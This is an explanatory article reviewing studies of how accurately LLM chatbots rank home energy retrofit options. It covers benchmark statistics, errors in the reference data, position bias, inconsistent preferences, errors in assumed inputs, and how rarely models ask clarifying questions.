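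Suppose three models always answer A and the other three always answer B. Six models form 15 pairs, and 6 of those pairs agree on every house, so the observed agreement is 40%. Half the answers are A and half are B, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.40 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = −0.2. Any other split of six fixed answers also gives −0.2, unless all six are the same, in which case kappa is zero divided by zero and so undefined. The negative values in the study could therefore arise if each model recommended the same package for every house but the models differed in which package they recommended.

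The researchers also measured whether the models were right about the same homes. For top-1 accuracy on carbon dioxide, kappa was −0.015, so the models' correct answers overlapped about as much as chance would predict. For payback it was 0.203, probably because most of the models failed in similar ways. ChatGPT o3 and Gemini 2.0 did best on carbon dioxide, and their correct answers overlapped least with those of the other models. A homeowner who asked all six models and followed the majority could therefore have rejected the advice of the two most accurate ones.

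To find out which of the 28 facts about a home influenced the choices, the researchers trained a random forest for each model. This is a large set of if–then rules, learned from data, that here predicts the model's choice from those facts. Facts that improve the predictions more get a higher importance score. The researchers did the same for the reference answers. For most models the pattern was similar to the reference, with county, state and the layout of the home at the top. The next most important facts included the home's orientation, age, wall insulation, windows and thermostat settings.

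The study takes this as a sign that the models roughly follow engineering logic. That seems too generous, for a few reasons:

- Random forests commonly give inflated importance to features with many possible values, because such features offer more ways to divide the data. The US has more than 3,100 counties, so most of the 400 homes could have had a county almost to themselves. If a model's choices were partly random, the forest might lean on the county even more.
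- Heating fuel came below orientation in the overall pattern, although it has a large effect on payback. According to *Decarbonizing Residential Space Heating with Heat Pumps in the United States*, an article in *Energy Policy*, heat pumps would cut bills by up to $3,000 for households that heat with electricity, propane or oil, and raise them by up to $1,500 for most households that heat with gas. It's hard to believe that the direction a house faces matters more.
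- An importance score shows that a fact is associated with the choice. It doesn't show that the model drew the right conclusion from it. Grok 3 gave unusual weight to heating fuel on the carbon dioxide question and had the lowest top-1 accuracy.

The household's usage level had an average importance of about 2.5% but played no part in the reasoning that the models wrote out. The researchers call that importance moderate and concluded that the models recognised the fact as relevant but failed to use it. The score doesn't establish that the models recognised its relevance. It is below the 3.6% that each of the 28 facts would get from an equal split, and a fact with no influence at all can score 2.5% in a random forest.

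### Why was carbon dioxide easier than payback?

The researchers call the carbon dioxide question technical and the payback question sociotechnical. They think the models can handle a clear engineering goal but struggle to balance costs, savings and local circumstances.

This may well be true of real retrofit decisions, but it doesn't fit the test very well. The payback period in the study is one number divided by another, and the prompt supplied the first. The reference answers didn't account for what the occupants wanted or for regional subsidies, which the paper lists as a limitation. How people use their homes affects the energy savings, so it matters for both questions.

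A simpler explanation is that an easy rule works for carbon dioxide, but no equally easy rule works for payback. Some models relied on the assumption that electric equipment should always replace fossil-fuel systems. This is a good assumption for carbon dioxide, since the simulations in *Heat Pumps for All?* showed heat pumps reducing greenhouse gas emissions in every US state at all three performance levels. But many gas-heated homes would end up with higher bills, so the assumption is a poor guide to payback.

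White, Present and colleagues (2024), in *ResStock 2024.2 Dataset Public Webinar*, show that adding the electric appliances increased total energy savings for every type of heat pump. This supports the earlier suggestion that a model could score well on carbon dioxide by always choosing the largest package. Three of the ten categories contain the full set of upgrades. If those three were the best for a given home, a model that picked among them at random would be right a third of the time on top-1 and every time on top-3. The actual scores were 39.9% on top-1 and 70.1% on top-3, a similar jump. This doesn't prove that the models followed such a rule, but the study can't rule it out without a fixed-answer baseline.

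Some packages also have no effect in some homes, which makes the test easier than it looks. White and colleagues explain that ResStock installs a geothermal heat pump only where a home has ducts, and keeps the existing system as backup only where that system burns fuel. The invented house has electric heaters, so it can't get a heat pump with the existing system as backup, and if it has no ducts, it can't get a geothermal one either. If the larger packages that contain these heat pumps also have no effect, only four of the ten categories would do anything, and a model that chose any of those four for carbon dioxide would be in the top five. NLR's *Issue Report* on measure applicability adds that 2.1% of the modelled homes lack the backup-system packages by mistake.

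### Errors in the payback reference answers

Some of the models' payback answers may have been better than their scores suggest, because the data behind the reference answers contain a known error. NREL's *Issue Report* on electricity and energy bills warns that the ResStock release used in the study contains incorrect electricity bills. The bills should have included a fixed charge of $120 a year. Instead, they included $10 before a retrofit and $144 after it, so every retrofitted home appeared to lose $134 a year. The price per kWh could also change, as in Maine, where it was 16.9 cents before the retrofit and 20.2 cents after. NREL describes some of the resulting savings as "nonsensical", since a home could use less electricity and still have a higher bill.

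The error matters most for cheap packages with small savings. The following example uses invented savings for a home in Ohio, where the two prices per kWh were almost the same.

| | Cost | Correct saving per year | Correct payback | Saving with the error | Payback with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost sealing and insulation | $1,300 | $180 | 7.2 years | $46 | 28 years |
| Heat pump | $5,130 | $600 | 8.6 years | $466 | 11 years |

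In this case, the cheapest option does pay back soonest, but it ranks second when payback is calculated from the faulty bills. A chatbot that correctly chose it would therefore be marked wrong.

The Michigan State researchers took their savings figures from this dataset, and their paper doesn't mention a correction. If they used the faulty figures, the reference answers were biased against the kind of package the models tended to choose. True payback accuracy could then be higher than 11%, but working out how much higher would require recalculating the savings. NREL recommends multiplying the electricity saved by a single price per kWh and adding the savings on other fuels.

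The researchers also don't explain how they ranked packages that raise the bill. They sorted packages from the shortest payback period to the longest. If a $5,130 heat pump adds $100 a year to the bill, dividing its price by the annual saving gives a payback of −51 years, and a simple sort would put that heat pump first. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is worth checking, because a reference answer that ranked such packages first would make sensible choices look worse than random ones.

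Later work by the same group suggests that faulty bills are not the whole explanation. In their 2026 paper, Shu and colleagues ran their own simulations and calculated bills before and after each retrofit with the same energy prices. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before giving it specialist training. Its three recommendations included the best measure for carbon dioxide in 79.3% of cases and the best for payback in 49.8%, compared with 33% by chance. The model still did worse on payback when the bills were consistent, although one small model is weak evidence about the leading chatbots.

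Choosing the cheapest option also worked much better with that set of measures. New lighting for a 150 m² house would cost about $173 on the paper's price list, compared with $3,707 for a water heater, and lighting took 36% of the top-three places for payback. Lighting could take only one of the three places for each home, so a share above a third means that some homes had fewer than three ranked measures, probably because the others never paid back. Choosing the cheapest measure can therefore be a bad rule or a fairly good one, depending on what else is on the list.

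More information about the home didn't help the untrained model either. When the researchers randomly removed up to 40% of the less essential details, its payback score rose from 49.8% to 64.8%. They suggest that the shorter description simplified the decision.

### No repeat with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 400-home test with models from 2026. The models tested came out between September 2024 and February 2025, according to the preprint. Current models are much better at multi-step calculations and would probably be less likely to confuse the lowest price with the shortest payback. They might also do better on savings if they can look up energy data or run a simulation, but a model with only the 28 facts and the price list would still have to estimate how much each package saves.

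Repeating the study would be fairly easy, since ResStock is public and the preprint gives the prices. The repeat would need corrected bills and a clear rule for packages that don't apply or never pay back. It should also report how often each category is the best answer, so readers can see whether a chatbot does better than someone who recommends the same package to everyone.

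## Why is ranking harder than listing?

A list of retrofit measures is right if it contains the good ones. A ranking must also place the better measure higher in every pair. Five measures form ten pairs, and the 16 packages in the Michigan State test form 120. The closer two measures are, the more accurate both estimates must be to rank them correctly.

### How errors scramble an order

Suppose two measures would truly save $1,000 and $900 a year. An adviser's estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30%, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 30% of the true value. The typical errors are then $300 and $270, and the typical error in the difference between the two estimates is √(300² + 270²) ≈ $404, about four times the true difference of $100. The adviser will therefore put the two measures in the right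 order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The odds improve as the gap widens. In this table, the better measure always saves $1,000 a year.

| True saving of the other measure | Chance of the right order | Average loss from choosing wrongly, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | 60% | $40 |
| $800 | 70% | $60 |
| $700 | 79% | $62 |
| $500 | 93% | $34 |
| $300 | 99% | $9 |

The last column is the chance of a wrong order multiplied by the saving the household would give up. Mistakes are most common when two measures save nearly the same amount, but the household then loses little by choosing the wrong one. The average loss is greatest when the gap is moderate, because it is large enough to matter but small enough that mistakes are still fairly common.

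The adviser would have to cut the error from 30% to about 6% to put the $1,000 and $900 measures in the right order 90% of the time. Asking a chatbot the same question ten times and averaging its estimates would raise the chance of a correct order from 60% to 78% if the errors varied randomly from one answer to the next. Averaging wouldn't help if the model overstated the savings from insulation every time.

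A shortlist of three is more reliable than a single top pick. If five measures truly save $1,000, $900, $800, $700 and $600, and the adviser's estimates have the same 30% errors, the best measure comes first in only 47% of the rankings but is among the top three in 85%. Guessing would give 20% and 60%. A single overestimated measure is enough to push the best one out of first place, but three have to overtake it at once to push it off the shortlist.

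An adviser can be good at shortlisting options but poor at picking the best one, using the same knowledge for both. Any adviser, human or machine, who works with rough estimates is likely to show some gap between listing and ranking.

### Chatbots against an expert ranking

In *Can large language models replace human experts?*, Chen, Darko and colleagues (2025) found that four chatbots identified the challenges of retrofitting buildings well but ranked them less reliably. They compared the chatbots' answers with a benchmark from human experts, using text correlation and semantic similarity (how close two texts are in meaning). More advanced versions did no better than the others.

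The researchers also varied the prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the rankings but not the identification of challenges. Adding knowledge about the field improved performance significantly, which fits Curcio's audit benchmark, where local records helped and extra reasoning didn't. Telling the chatbot to act as an expert had little effect, which is not surprising because the instruction adds no facts about buildings.

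Chen and colleagues attribute the poor rankings to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up through practice and seldom write down. A contractor who has managed fifty retrofits may know that residents' objections delay projects more than technical problems do, but never have published this. A model's training text would cover both obstacles but might not show which one is worse.

This explanation is plausible, but the prompt experiments suggest that it's incomplete. Step-by-step prompting gives a model no new knowledge, so where it improved a ranking, the model must already have had something useful that it hadn't applied. Some of what the chatbots lacked was also ordinary information about the field rather than tacit knowledge, since researchers could write it into a prompt.

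The scoring may also have widened the gap. Under semantic similarity, a model gets credit for naming roughly the same obstacle as the experts, which is fairly easy, while the experts' ranking is an opinion that other experts might not share. Still, the result is consistent with the 400-home test, where the models did poorly on payback even though the researchers had supplied the options.

### The order of the options

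When a homeowner asks a chatbot to choose between three quotes, the order in which they type them can affect which one it recommends.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among eight products, shuffling them between trials. All three models favoured the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose it about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, and telling the models to ignore position barely reduced it. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a user can't learn a model's bias once and correct for it from then on.

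In another test, the researchers made one product slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones. The prices were on the page, so the models didn't have to estimate anything. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest product more than 63% of the time. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed it in about 9% of trials with a small price difference. Larger discounts led to far fewer mistakes, as wider gaps did in the savings example.

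The order of the options matters much less when a question has one clearly right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer choices on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test changed GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 98.7%. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer among four positions in a general knowledge test in English. Accuracy varied by 1.5 to 8.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, depending on the prompt, and by as much as 57 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

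But retrofit options are often close, and even recent models' choices between close options can depend on the order in which they are shown. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of almost identical experiment designs, one of which had a deliberate flaw. They showed each pair in both orders and left out pairs that some models had found easy. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in about 66% of single comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Its choice therefore changed with the order for about 46% of pairs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did much better, choosing correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, but many of its choices still depended on the order.

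People seem to be less affected by order than models are. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order when the researchers matched products on price or rating, and they usually favoured the second product shown. Order changed human shoppers' choices by only 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, the humans chose between unmatched products, which is an easier task.

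It's unclear how far step-by-step reasoning helps when there is no single right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that four small models became more biased by position when they explained their reasoning first, and one switched to favouring the opposite position. This may be because small models reason badly. Or reasoning may help when it can lead to a definite answer, and otherwise mostly supply arguments for a choice the model already favoured.

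*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as the number of options grew, models' choices shifted towards those listed early, even though the right answers were spread evenly through the list. A chatbot that suggests too many measures could therefore make its own ranking harder.

A model's ranking can change with the order in which it receives the options, and combining rankings from several shuffled lists reduces this effect. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small models rank the same 25 films or books in 20 different input orders. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, so two rankings of the same items disagreed on 15% to 21% of pairs on average. The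 researchers read the rankings directly from the models' probabilities, so random variation between runs did not cause the disagreement. Combining three shuffled runs raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80.

A homeowner with three quotes can check a chatbot's recommendation by asking again in a new conversation with the quotes in reverse order. If the recommendation changes, the chatbot has no firm basis for preferring one quote to another. If it stays the same, it may still be wrong, because a model that always picks the cheapest quote will make the same choice in any order.

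### Preferences that go in circles

A ranking can also fail because the comparisons behind it contradict one another. If a chatbot prefers insulation to a heat pump, a heat pump to new windows, and new windows to insulation, no ranking can agree with all three choices. *ELSPR* (2025), which examined LLMs that judge texts, gives two reasons for such circles: the differences may be too small for the model to detect, or each option may be better in a different respect.

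Conflicting criteria can produce a circle even when every fact is correct. Suppose that in a certain house the three measures rank as follows.

| | Lowest cost | Largest saving | Most comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Insulation | Heat pump | Windows |
| 2nd | Heat pump | Windows | Insulation |
| 3rd | Windows | Insulation | Heat pump |

Insulation beats the heat pump on cost and comfort. The heat pump beats the windows on cost and saving, and the windows beat insulation on saving and comfort. An adviser who always prefers the measure that wins on two of the three criteria cannot rank them, because each measure loses to another.

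Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend checking for circles before trusting a ranking. They use the coefficient of consistency, a measure from the statisticians Kendall and Smith:

ζ = 1 − T ÷ Tₘₐₓ

where T is the number of circular triples and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible for that many items. Suppose a chatbot compares five measures two at a time. One measure wins all four of its comparisons, one loses all four, and the other three form a circle. Five measures can form at most five circular triples, so ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The chatbot has a clear favourite and a clear loser, but its order for the middle three is arbitrary.

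The researchers tested three small models on deciding which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients a doctor should see first. A Llama model contradicted itself least within a run. A Qwen model usually contradicted itself most but gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. So a ranking without contradictions may still change the next time someone asks for it. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that these checks can't detect a perfectly consistent bias. For example, a chatbot that always ranks measures by purchase price would get a perfect ζ of 1.

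Larger models probably have fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Utility Engineering* (2025) put the rate below 1% for the largest models it tested, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that circular preferences became rarer as capability rose across 20 models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes that models' preferences are so coherent. When it varied the statements that models had to choose between, GPT-5.4 was less coherent than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini, at 58.6% against 74.3%. All three studies tested models' own preferences, such as which tasks they would choose to do, so they are only indirect evidence about technical advice.

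### Whose priorities does the ranking use?

Even with perfect figures, a chatbot can't rank measures for a household without deciding how much each criterion matters. Decision analysts make this step explicit. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, adapted for LLMs, the decision-maker lists the criteria and compares them two at a time to say which matters more. Those comparisons give each criterion a weight, and a check similar to ζ shows whether they contradict one another. Each option then gets a score:

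score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where w is the weight of a criterion and s is how well the option does on it.

Here is how that could work for the invented house described earlier. The scores out of ten are made up.

| | Lower bills | Comfort | Little disruption | Total for owner A | Total for owner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A's weights | 60% | 20% | 20% | | |
| Owner B's weights | 20% | 40% | 40% | | |
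| Air sealing and attic insulation | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Heat pump | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Owner A should choose the heat pump and owner B the sealing and insulation, although they agree on every fact about the house. If comfort and disruption split the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses when the weight on bills passes about 38%. A firm budget can override the scores, because an owner with $5,000 and no way to borrow can't buy the $5,130 heat pump.

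People who ask a chatbot what to do about their heating bill rarely mention such things as a plan to move in four years or a baby who sleeps in the room where the work would take place. The chatbot can ask, or it can use its own weights. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues told the models that the shopper had given no particular requirements. For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 stars in a product's rating then offset a 67% higher price. The same increase offset a price about a third higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and a quarter higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three chatbots with the same facts could therefore give three different rankings, and nobody could call any of them wrong without knowing what the shopper wanted.

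Having an LLM work through the formal method doesn't reliably solve this. On the legal questions in Han and colleagues' test, instructions to follow the whole process raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.3% to 78.3% but made two smaller models noticeably worse. People also find the method hard. The researchers had to discard 12 of 20 sets of judgments from groups of law students because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. The legal questions also had accepted answers, whereas no benchmark contains the right weights for a particular family.

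Stating a priority helps. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to put price first, the models became much more sensitive to price, although position still affected their choices. A user can also ask for the weight given to each criterion. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) proposes that LLMs draft "starter" models of climate policy choices, with criteria and scores that the people affected can then revise. A homeowner could ask for a similar table and change the weights to see whether the top measure changes. The scores would still need checking, since a chatbot can get those wrong as well.

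## Why are the figures wrong when the arithmetic is right?

When a chatbot built on one of the best models of late 2026 gives a wrong payback period, the arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models with tools, such as the ability to write and run programs) 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions.

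Calculating a payback period takes a few multiplications and a division, but the hard part is knowing which numbers to use. The physics problems were well defined, and the researchers often added the values the agent needed to reach a numerical answer. For a problem about axions, which are hypothetical particles, they gave the particle's mass and speed, the strength of its interaction with light and the properties of the material. Two prompts still left a convention open, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer to each.

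Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after physicists have built a theory, chosen a question and turned it into something they can compute. A homeowner who asks how to cut a heating bill is still at the beginning, so the chatbot has to decide what to calculate and then find or guess the inputs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers rejected papers by leading agents, so it doesn't directly concern household advice. But a retrofit question involves both kinds of task. Once somebody has set the inputs, the payback has one right answer that a program can check. The heat a house needs also has a true value, but usually nobody checks the chatbot's guess against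 it.

### Five steps and their guesses

Two of the models in the Michigan State study, ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1, wrote out their reasoning in detail. ChatGPT o3 mixed explanation with Python code and DeepSeek R1 used only prose, but *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* describes the same five steps in both. The table applies these steps to the invented house from earlier, with both measures installed. The dryer in step 4 is an extra example.

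| Step | Example | Where a guess can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the home's energy load from facts such as floor area and location | 150 m² × 40 kWh per m² = 6,000 kWh | 40 kWh per m² |
| 2. Take off a percentage for insulation and air sealing | 6,000 − one third = 4,000 kWh | One third |
| 3. Divide by the efficiency of the heating equipment | 4,000 ÷ 3 = 1,333 kWh | Efficiency in real use |
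| 4. Assume what the appliances use before and after | Dryer: 800 − 500 = 300 kWh saved | Both consumption figures |
| 5. Add up the results and compare the packages | Heating bill falls from $900 to $200 | Price per kWh |

Each guess in the last column is an unsupported figure, a number with no source, measurement or calculation to justify it, whether or not it's right. Step 3 has the most support because the prompt included each heat pump's nominal efficiency rating, but efficiency in use depends on the weather and the installation. The prompt also included the cost of each package. The groups of household facts that the paper describes don't include energy prices, so the models probably had to assume those too.

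Someone who checks this reasoning line by line may find no mistake, because the steps are a simplified version of what an engineer would do and the sums can all be correct.

Errors in the inputs multiply. If a model's figures for the heat load and the fraction saved by insulation are each 30% too high, and its energy price is 20% too high, the predicted saving is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.03 times the true one. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the three errors are independent and typically of those sizes, the typical error in the saving is about √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 47%.

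An early mistake can also spread to several answers. In a set of linked physics problems, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 made a sign error near the start of its analysis and carried it through the set. The error was a large part of why it solved fewer problems with web access (21) than without (26).

Shu and Zhao report that different assumed loads and percentages led to different estimates and final choices. They don't compare the assumed values with the simulated ones, so it's unclear which step causes the most error.

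### Which errors change the ranking?

In the invented house, the sealing and insulation cost $4,500 and save $300 a year, while the heat pump costs $5,130 and saves $600 a year. Here is how the payback periods change when a chatbot gets one thing wrong but does all the arithmetic correctly.

| The chatbot's mistake | Sealing and insulation | Heat pump | Pays back first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 8.6 years | Heat pump |
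| Heat load of 3,000 kWh instead of 6,000 | 30 years | 17.1 years | Heat pump |
| Electricity at $0.10 per kWh instead of $0.15 | 22.5 years | 12.8 years | Heat pump |
| Insulation saves 15% of the heat instead of a third | 33 years | 8.6 years | Heat pump |
| Heat pump costs $10,000 instead of $5,130 | 15 years | 16.7 years | Sealing and insulation |
| House has gas heating instead of electric | 36 years | 68 years | Sealing and insulation |

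Halving the heat load halves both savings, so both payback periods double and their order stays the same. The wrong electricity price also changes both savings by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the order either. A mistake about the heat pump's price affects only the heat pump, and here it is large enough to reverse the order. The mistake about insulation also affects only one option, but it makes insulation look worse when it already ranked second, so the order doesn't change. The chatbot would rank insulation first only if it assumed that insulation saves more than 58% of the heat.

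The last row assumes a gas boiler that turns 80% of the energy in the gas into useful heat, with gas at $0.05 per kWh. The house would then burn 6,000 ÷ 0.8 = 7,500 kWh of gas a year, which costs $375. Insulation saves a third of that, or $125. The heat pump still uses 2,000 kWh of electricity, which costs $300, so it saves only $75. A mistake about the heating fuel therefore affects the two measures unequally. Changing the assumed fuel to gas cuts the predicted saving from insulation by 58% and the saving from the heat pump by 88%.

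The algebra shows why. The yearly savings are

insulation: f × Q × h

heat pump: Q × (h − e ÷ c)

where Q is the heat the house needs, h is what the household now pays for each kWh of heat, f is the share of heat that insulation saves, e is the price of electricity and c is the heat pump's efficiency. Q multiplies both savings, so it drops out of the comparison. With electric heaters, h equals e, and the price of electricity drops out too. With gas it doesn't, because the price of electricity then affects only the heat pump. At $0.15 per kWh for electricity, the heat pump pays back first if the household now pays more than about 8 cents for a kWh of heat. Electric heaters cost 15 cents and the gas boiler about 6.

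If an error multiplies every saving by the same factor, the figures are wrong but the options still rank in the same order. An error that affects one option more than the others can reverse that order.

The heat pump's saving in a gas-heated house is also very sensitive to small errors, because it's the difference between two bills of similar size. If electricity costs 10% more than the chatbot assumed, the heat pump costs $330 a year to run instead of $300. The saving falls from $75 to $45, and the payback period rises from 68 years to 114.

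A shared error can still lead to a bad decision, because the household also has to decide whether to do anything at all. If the heat pump lasts 15 years, it is worth buying with a payback of 8.6 years but not with one of 17.1 years. An error in the heat load is shared only if the model uses the same load throughout, which ChatGPT did not do in the Oslo answer described earlier.

### Prices from another place or year

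Purchase prices are a common source of errors that affect only one option. In the invented house, the heat pump no longer pays for itself sooner than the alternative once its price passes $9,000 (15 years × $600). A local installer could easily quote more than that for a difficult job.

Insulation prices vary at least as much. On Shu and Zhao's price list, sealing and insulating all 150 m² of the invented house would cost between $1,260 and $6,297 and pay back in 4 to 21 years. Insulation is much better value than the heat pump at the lowest price but much worse at the highest, so a mid-range figure from a chatbot doesn't establish which is the better choice.

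The Michigan State test used national averages throughout, so it didn't measure how well chatbots know local prices. A model could score well on it and still mislead a household in a region where heat pumps cost twice the average.

An outdated energy price can change which upgrade ranks first in some houses but not in others. Suppose the house has the gas boiler, and the chatbot uses an electricity price of $0.10 from several years ago when the price is now $0.15. It would predict that the heat pump saves $175 a year and pays for itself in 29 years, ranking it ahead of insulation at 36 years. With the current price, insulation comes first. In the house with electric heaters, the same mistake would not change the order.

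Web access should help more with prices than it did with physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, it made little difference to most agents' scores, and the researchers concluded that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. Unlike a formula from a 2020 paper, an electricity price from 2020 is probably out of date. A chatbot that searches the web may still find the wrong price, such as the cost of the equipment without installation or the price in another state.

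### Facts the model had but didn't use

Even when the user states the facts, a model may calculate with data or formulas that don't match them. On one physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper on the web and used its starting data instead of the data in the prompt. It didn't make this mistake without web access. On another problem, which had four dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime without adapting them. Similarly, a chatbot could find a good guide to heat pumps in gas-heated homes and copy its savings into advice for a house with electric heaters.

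Chatbots also fail this way on simpler questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that made the question different, and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This suggests chatbots are more likely to make mistakes about an unusual house, such as one with a recent extension or an unheated floor, than about a typical one.

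The models in the retrofit study left the household's usage level out of their written reasoning. For heating, this omission affects the estimates for different measures in mostly the same way, because a family that keeps the house cool needs less heat whichever measure it chooses. Ignoring the number of occupants affects the estimates unevenly, because more people use more hot water, which raises the saving from a heat-pump water heater but has little effect on the saving from attic insulation.

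The researchers suggest telling the model which facts directly affect energy use, but they didn't test this. Adding facts alone doesn't reliably fix the problem, since the small Qwen model did better on payback when it was given fewer.

### Chatbots rarely ask for what is missing

A chatbot could avoid many of these errors by asking a question or two. In the invented house, the answer to "Do you heat with gas or electricity?" determines the ranking, while knowing the exact floor area would only make the figures more accurate.

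Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured how often models ask a question before answering. They took 250 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. The first blurred what the person wanted done, and the second also removed details, such as a budget. They recorded whether the model's first reply was a question or an answer.

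| Share of first replies that asked a question | Complete request | Aim blurred | Aim blurred and details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with a prompt that encourages questions | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after special training | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

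The prompt made Qwen ask far more often, but Qwen asked almost as often when nothing was missing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports similar trouble with prompting alone. The models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training worked much better in the test by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, but their simulated user always cooperated. Real users may answer only part of a question or ignore it.

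A chatbot that rarely asks questions can still give good advice. It can write "if you heat with gas, start with insulation; if you heat with electricity, look at a heat pump first", which may suit a homeowner better than a question would. A test that sorts first replies into questions and answers gives no credit for this. But Qwen's answers did get worse when it had less information. The researchers scored how well the final answer covered what the person had wanted, with a penalty for unsupported assumptions. Qwen scored 0.58 on complete requests and 0.38 on the vaguest ones. After the training, its score on the vaguest requests rose to 0.67.

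Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that something is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on general knowledge questions. When asked whether an ambiguous question was ambiguous, most models said yes 60% to 80% of the time, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time instead of asking for clarification. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful.

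Giving the models relevant passages made them ask even fewer clarifying questions. This is a drawback of retrieval, which otherwise improves advice by supplying local facts. A passage about heat pumps can make a user's question look answerable even though it contains no information about how that user's house is heated.

Tests in medicine and software also show that what a model asks matters as much as how often it asks. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), a patient gave clinical information only when the model asked for it. The models' questions revealed a recent long car ride, a warning sign for a blood clot, in all six runs about calf pain, but revealed the patient's diabetes in only one of six runs about vomiting. When the patient later mentioned skipping insulin, every model identified the danger. The runs were few, but the models clearly had medical knowledge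 that they hadn't used to choose their questions.

Agents that carry out long tasks ask users questions more often than chatbots do, at least when developers give them a tool for it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 52% of sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked its first question, on average, 43% of the way through its work, when much of what it had done may already have depended on a guess. *LHAW* (2026) found that a tool for asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate on incomplete coding tasks by 22 percentage points, to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79% with the tool, no more than without it.

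Newer models than these may ask for missing facts more often. But ordinary benchmarks give developers little reason to work on this, because they usually supply every fact and score only the final answer, as *When and What to Ask* (2026) points out. The Oslo experiment is a small example of this effect. ChatGPT asked for missing facts in only one run, and the researchers recorded that run as not completed.

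### Different figures from the same question

Each guess can also change from one run to the next, and the answer changes with it. Suppose a chatbot assumes in one run that the invented house needs 5,000 kWh of heat and that insulation saves 20% of it. The saving is $150 a year and the payback period is 30 years. In the next run, it assumes 7,000 kWh and 35%, so the saving is about $368 a year and the payback period is 12 years. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, and both calculations are correct.

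The Michigan State researchers didn't report how often repeated questions produced conflicting recommendations. *Humanity's First Exam* has much better data on consistency, but not for retrofits. Its questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

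| | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
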